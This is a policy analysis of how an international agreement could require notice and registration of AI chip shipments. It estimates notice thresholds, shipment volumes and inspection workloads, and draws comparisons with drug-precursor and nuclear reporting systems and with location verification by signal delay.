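The number of chips that matters for an international agreement depends on which training runs the agreement forbids and how long those runs could continue before anyone noticed. In its November rule, BIS says that the computing power it restricts can train or run advanced models, but that does not establish the number.

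Training limits are usually set as a total number of arithmetic operations. Grunewald and Fist assume that an H100 runs at 40% of its peak speed during training, which comes to about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations a day. The table applies this estimate to three possible limits.

| Operations needed to break the limit | H100s needed in 90 days | H100s needed in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 325 | 80 |
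| 10²⁵ | 3,250 | 800 |
| 10²⁶ | 32,500 | 8,000 |

A group of 758 H100s, which totals just over 12 million TPP, could exceed the lowest limit in 39 days. It would take slightly more than a year to exceed the middle limit and more than ten years to exceed the highest.

The threshold for notice should be well below the number of chips needed to exceed a limit on computation, because a buyer can combine several orders. Grunewald and Fist warn that smugglers can combine many small orders of servers into much larger clusters in China. The notice threshold for plutonium is 1 kilogram, an eighth of the roughly 8 kilograms needed for a bomb. The same ratio would put the threshold for chips at about 400 H100s, if the limit were 10²⁵ operations and inspectors could expect to find a secret cluster within 90 days. If the cluster might stay hidden for a year, the threshold would fall to about 100.

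So the CNAS figure of 100 chips is reasonable for H100-class hardware and a limit of 10²⁵ operations. It is too high for a limit of 10²⁴, since someone with 80 H100s could break that limit in a year. By this method, the 12 million TPP threshold would be low enough for a limit of 10²⁶ but too high for 10²⁵.

These estimates assume 16-bit arithmetic, and they are lower for newer chips. About 800 Rubin chips could perform 10²⁵ such operations in 90 days, which would require four times as many H100s. A buyer could acquire the 800 chips through eight orders of 100.

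### Low or high?

The strongest reason for a low threshold is that chips bought in many small orders work together just as well as chips bought in one large order. A low threshold also forces a smuggler to use more companies and more sales, each of which may leave evidence. Grunewald and Fist expect reporting to be a minor burden even for small distributors, because they sell few enough chips to fill in the forms by hand.

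The authority's workload is a stronger reason for a high threshold than the sellers' workload. BIS had about $55 million a year for export enforcement when Grunewald and Fist wrote, and reportedly only two in-house Mandarin speakers in May 2024. An agency that small cannot investigate every sale of a few servers. A high threshold would also spare universities and small companies from announcing their plans, and fewer honest buyers would unknowingly break the rule.

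But the workload argument applies mainly to advance notices, which somebody must read before the chips leave. A computer can store reports of small transfers until an investigator needs them. A chip agreement could therefore set a high threshold for advance notice and a very low one for later reports, as the nuclear rules do. If governments forbid training runs above 10²⁵ operations, advance notice might start at about 6 million TPP, or 400 H100s, and sellers would report every server after delivery.

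The authority could then add up each owner's purchases over the past year, instead of only three months, and require advance notice of further orders once the total passed 6 million TPP. It could also look for sellers whose orders repeatedly fall just below the threshold, and inspect some small deliveries at random.

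## Can notice of every shipment work for mass-market chips?

Governments declared 29 Schedule 1 transfers to the OPCW for 2023, and the IAEA receives about 500,000 records of nuclear transfers a year. Chip makers sell several million AI chips every quarter, so an authority could not read a separate notice for each one. But companies ship many chips at a time in servers and racks, so an authority would have fewer notices to read if it required one per shipment.

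### How many chips companies sell

Nvidia does not regularly publish unit sales. Epoch AI estimates them by dividing the company's AI computing revenue by its chip prices (*Methodology*). The same method gives a rough range for 2026, using Nvidia's data-center revenue of $89.0 billion in the quarter to July (Estrada, 2026) and $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October (NVIDIA).

| Quarter ending | Data-center revenue | Chips at $80,000 each | Chips at $40,000 each |
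|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | 1.1 million | 2.2 million |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | 1.3 million | 2.7 million |

The lower price is close to the $43,000 that Epoch AI estimates for a B300. The higher price allows for Rubin systems, which the market research firm TrendForce expects to cost roughly twice as much as the previous generation (*NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates*, 2026). It also allows for networking equipment, which Nvidia counts in its data-center revenue.

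The true figure is probably near the middle. Epoch AI's estimates for the third quarter of 2025 add up to 1.03 million Nvidia chips. Nvidia's data-center revenue in the nearest fiscal quarter was about $51 billion, or about $50,000 a chip. At that price, Nvidia would have sold about 2.2 million chips in the quarter to October 2026. Rubin chips have probably raised the average price since then, but a forecast in I-Connect007's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* puts them at only 22% of the company's high-end shipments for 2026.

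At October's pace, Nvidia would sell 5.4 to 10.8 million chips a year. Forecasts of rack shipments fit the lower half of that range. Morgan Stanley expected shipments of 70,000 to 80,000 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks in 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA GB200/300 NVL72 rack monthly shipment statistics, expected to triple next year?* (2025). Those racks would hold 5.0 to 5.8 million chips, not counting chips in smaller servers. Wccftech (2025) reported an estimate of up to 60,000 racks for the Blackwell Ultra generation alone.

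Some published figures for chip shipments measure computing power, not the number of chips. In *The 1 Number That Shows Why Nvidia Is Not Done Growing*, Duprey (2026) describes 2.96 million "H100-equivalents" in the last quarter of 2025 as a unit volume. A B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s in Epoch AI's data, so Nvidia probably shipped about 1.2 million chips.

Epoch AI's estimates for the third quarter of 2025 add up to 2.7 million chips for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. That sum is too high, because Epoch AI later cut its estimate of Amazon's total deployed Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog*. Reducing Amazon's figure for the quarter in proportion leaves about 2.4 million chips, of which Nvidia made 42%. If Nvidia's share has not changed, the five companies now sell 13 to 26 million chips a year.

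Epoch AI cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips by 1.1 million after Amazon disclosed its own volumes. That correction is nearly eight times the median estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024. An authority that relied on outside estimates could therefore be wrong by more chips than it was trying to find, even though the manufacturer had the right number in its sales records.

The number of chips shipped also grows more slowly than their total computing power. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia shipped 1.07 million chips in the third quarter of 2024 and slightly fewer a year later, but the total computing power it shipped almost tripled. This was partly because Nvidia had nearly stopped shipping the H20, a weaker chip made for China. An authority should still plan for more notices each year, because TrendForce expects rack shipments to grow by more than 50% in 2027.

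### From chips to shipments

The table divides these annual totals into shipments of different sizes. The third row uses the average purchase in the Singapore server case, about 22 servers.

| What each shipment contains | Chips | Nvidia shipments a year | All five makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server | 8 | 675,000 to 1.35 million | 1.6 to 3.3 million |
| One rack | 72 | 75,000 to 150,000 | 180,000 to 360,000 |
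| 22 servers | 176 | 31,000 to 61,000 | 74,000 to 148,000 |
| Ten racks | 720 | 7,500 to 15,000 | 18,000 to 36,000 |

The assumed price changes the answer by a factor of two, whereas the size of the shipments changes it by a factor of 90.

A chip usually changes hands more than once on its way to a data center. Suppose each shipment changes hands three times, and the sender and receiver both give notice each time. If companies shipped ten racks at a time, the authority would receive roughly 110,000 to 220,000 notices a year, fewer than the IAEA's 500,000 records. If they shipped and reported every server separately, it would receive 10 to 20 million.

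### Advance notice for drug precursors

Governments already exchange tens of thousands of advance notices a year about precursors, the chemicals used to make illegal drugs. Many of these chemicals also have ordinary uses, such as acetone, a common solvent. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors the UN drug treaties, has run an online system for the notices since 2006. Before a shipment leaves, the exporting government posts a notice for the importing government, which can check the buyer and object to the shipment.

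The system handled more than 34,000 planned shipments in 2025, and more than 190 countries and territories took part, according to UN News (2026). INCB's July 2025 slides, *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025), report about 500,000 notices since 2006 and registered users in 170 countries and territories.

Importing governments have viewed 85% of the notices. If that rate held in 2025, they left about 5,000 of that year's notices unopened. An official can also view a notice without calling the importer or checking its licence, so the share that receives real scrutiny must be below 85% and could be far below it.

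Some notices do stop diversions. INCB credits the system with keeping 3 tons of a fentanyl precursor out of illegal hands in 2025, enough to make 1.4 to 3.3 tons of the drug. The headline of Global Issues' *UN drug alert stops shipment* (2026) puts this at 1.6 billion lethal doses, which at 2 milligrams a dose corresponds to the top of INCB's range. The case shows that notice can work when somebody reads it in time, but not how often that happens, because INCB presents it as a success story and does not compare it with the shipments that got through.

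UN News also reports INCB's view that very few legally made narcotic drugs reach illegal markets. That view concerns finished medicines, which governments monitor mainly through yearly estimates and statistics, so it is not evidence that the precursor notices work.

Several features keep the precursor system manageable. Notices go to the importing governments, so INCB does not have to judge every shipment itself. The 34,000 notices a year average about 180 for each of 190 countries, or one every two days, though large importers will get many more. The 1988 drug convention requires notices only for importing governments that have asked for them. Only national authorities can log in to the system, which protects commercial information.

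INCB also publishes estimates of how much of certain precursors each country legitimately needs in a year. An official who sees a notice for three times that amount knows to look more closely. A chip authority could use a data center's power supply in the same way. A 20-megawatt site can power about 8,000 chips at the density of Nvidia's Rubin design. If a notice listed 20,000 chips for that site, software could flag it before an official reads it.

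The system's main weakness is that it covers only listed chemicals. Traffickers switch to substitutes, including "designer" precursors with no known legitimate use, and governments have added more than two dozen substances to the list since 2014. INCB circulates lists of likely substitutes, and since 2022 it has offered a voluntary version of the notice system for chemicals outside the treaty. Exporters' governments used it for more than 700 shipments in 2024. Chip companies can legally design products just below a performance limit, so an agreement on chips might also need a voluntary notice system for chips that its definition does not yet cover.

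Governments also give notice of exports of strong radioactive sources, such as the cobalt-60 in some radiotherapy machines. The IAEA's nonbinding guidance sorts sources by how dangerous they are. The importing country should receive notice before each shipment in the top two categories, but its consent is needed only for the top one. Chip rules could similarly reserve the strictest procedure for the largest shipments.

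### Ways to cut the load

Suppose Nvidia ships 75,000 racks a year, the middle of Morgan Stanley's forecast. If sellers sent a separate advance notice for each rack, the authority would receive about 205 notices a day, more than twice as many as INCB's system handles.

Lighter duties for approved operators would remove most of these notices. TrendForce estimates that five large North American cloud companies will buy about 60% of the racks in 2026, or 45,000 racks in this example. If each company has 40 campuses and sends one class notice a month for each campus, listing the racks it expects, the authority would receive 2,400 notices a year from these companies instead of 45,000.

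These five companies own much of the computing power that an agreement would try to monitor, so even with approval they should still have to confirm each delivery by serial number and let inspectors count their chips. The authority would also need to be able to withdraw approval quickly, since a smuggler's front company would have good reason to apply for it.

The other 30,000 racks would go to smaller buyers. If they travelled in lots of five, sellers would send 6,000 individual notices. Together with the class notices, that makes 8,400 a year, or 23 a day. If an official spent two hours on each, the work would occupy about ten people full time. Including smaller servers and other makers' chips might raise the total fivefold, to 42,000. The authority would then need about 50 people and would handle only slightly more notices than INCB does.

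This saving will shrink if sales spread across more buyers. The five companies' share of racks was about 70% in 2025. In the quarter to October 2026, the largest cloud companies spent $60.1 billion on Nvidia's data-center products and other buyers spent $47.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Sales to the other buyers nearly tripled in a year, while sales to the largest cloud companies grew 71%.

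Reporting by chip makers and server assemblers would reduce the reporting work for smaller companies further down the chain. Two unnamed customers accounted for 39% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2025, according to Manufacturing Dive. They may be companies that assemble servers for others, in which case a few factories could provide the first records for much of the world's supply of AI chips. An assembler could scan each board as it builds a rack and send the authority a list linking every chip to its server and rack. Later holders would need to report only the rack's number, unless someone took the rack apart.

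Chips that a company designs for its own data centers are simpler still. When Convergence Analysis studied the market before the 2024 US election, most designers other than Nvidia and AMD rented out access to their chips instead of selling them, so there were few changes of ownership to report. But Google has since begun selling its chips to outside customers such as Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

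Automatic filing would save typing at every stage. The software that exporters use for their US export filings could send the chip authority a copy with the serial numbers attached. The records would also be easy to store. At 100 characters per chip, a year's records for 26 million chips would take up 2.6 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

Checking mismatched records would take far more work. If a chip register's software matched only 25% of shipments, as the IAEA's does for international transfers, staff would have to check 31,500 of the 42,000 by hand. At the 95% match rate reported for domestic nuclear transfers, they would have to check 2,100. The authority could therefore save more labour by requiring a shared reference number than by raising the threshold for notice.

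Random checks would let inspectors examine a small share of shipments while making repeated cheating risky. If inspectors check a fraction *p* of shipments at random, and a smuggler diverts *n* shipments, the chance that they check at least one of those is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If inspectors checked 2% of shipments, a smuggler who diverted 41 shipments would face a 56% chance that at least one of them would be inspected. If they checked 5%, the chance would be 88%. Checking 5% of 42,000 shipments a year would take 2,100 inspections. According to the IAEA (2025), its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024, so an agency of similar size could manage this.

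A smuggler who diverted everything in one shipment would face only the 5% risk. The authority should therefore inspect large shipments and new companies more often, and choose among the rest at random. The formula also assumes that an inspector who opens the crate will recognize a dummy server. It covers only announced shipments, so customs officers would have to find the others.

### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

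A chip can also help to confirm its own location. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends it a signal, the chip returns a reply that proves its identity, and the server times the round trip. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so:

maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away, so it could be in a data center in Malaysia but not in mainland China. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, so the method can raise false alarms. To make a chip seem closer, someone would have to extract its secret key and answer from a nearer machine.

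Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported in 2025 that companies already used location verification commercially and that researchers had demonstrated it on H100s. Nvidia said its chips could already gather the necessary data. But the tracking features were dormant in the chips it had sold, and the company had not endorsed the bill that would require them.

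The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group whose staff have promoted the idea, estimated that the software update might cost less than $1 million and take as little as six months. It also estimated that the network would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Industry groups called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a technical review first. Convergence Analysis had earlier judged that hardware security features would be hard to introduce and probably possible to bypass. The demonstration shows that the method works on a chip whose owner cooperates, but it doesn't show how well the method would resist an owner with millions of dollars to gain.

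The method also cannot reach a chip in a crate, or one that its owner keeps offline. It may not distinguish between two data centers in the same city, and it does not reveal who is using the chip.

Location checks could still replace some notices. When chips move between two distant monitored sites, a reply from near the new site would confirm their arrival, so nobody would need to file a receipt. The authority could also query all registered chips every week and investigate any that had stopped answering. It would still need notice of shipments to countries outside the agreement. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, so China would probably insist on helping to run the landmark servers.

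### Staff, smugglers and delay

Sceptics have good evidence that the US government lacks the staff to run such a system today. BIS had $55 million for export enforcement in 2025, about what Nvidia's data-center business now takes in every 70 minutes. Transformer describes the agency's resources as "extremely constrained". According to Convergence Analysis, the President could order BIS to create a chip register but would typically need Congress to pay for it.

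Funding is the easier part of this problem. A $10 fee on each Nvidia chip would raise $54 million to $108 million a year, enough to double BIS's enforcement budget, and would add about 0.02% to the price of a B300. Hiring investigators who speak the right languages and understand the hardware would take longer. Other governments in the agreement would also need staff, and some have less experience with export controls than BIS.

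Another objection is that honest companies would file notices while smugglers ignored the requirement. Known smuggling methods support this objection, because a shell company that planned to send chips on to China would not give notice of that final shipment.

However, smugglers mostly get their chips from honest manufacturers, who would have registered them. When the shell company failed to show the chips to an inspector, the authority would have their serial numbers and the name of the distributor that sold them. It could then examine that distributor's other customers. Convergence Analysis expects a worldwide register to reduce smuggling almost immediately, but nobody has tried one for AI chips. The drug precursor case is better evidence, although officials there stopped a shipment that somebody had announced.

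Companies also worry about delay. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an Nvidia chip at three to six years, so a chip that sits in a warehouse for 30 days loses 1.4% to 2.7% of its working life. For a $43,000 B300, that is a loss of about $590 to $1,180, which could approach $12 million on an order of 10,000 chips.

Large orders can usually avoid this delay if sellers give notice during manufacturing. Nvidia had $390 billion of supply commitments at the end of October 2026, some for several years ahead, which suggests production plans exist long before delivery. But the largest cloud companies brought their first Rubin systems into service in about a month, according to Tom's Hardware, so a 30-day wait after manufacturing would roughly double that time.

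Supporters of notification reply that AI chips come from few suppliers and are valuable enough to justify the paperwork. The chips in a server with eight B300s are worth an estimated $344,000, so even a notice that took $200 of staff time to prepare would add less than 0.1% to the cost. The chips in a ten-rack shipment are worth about $31 million.

Supporters also argue that companies already keep the necessary data. This is well established for manufacturers and large exporters, which report quantities to BIS and file shipping details electronically. It is much less certain for small resellers, some of whom may not record serial numbers.
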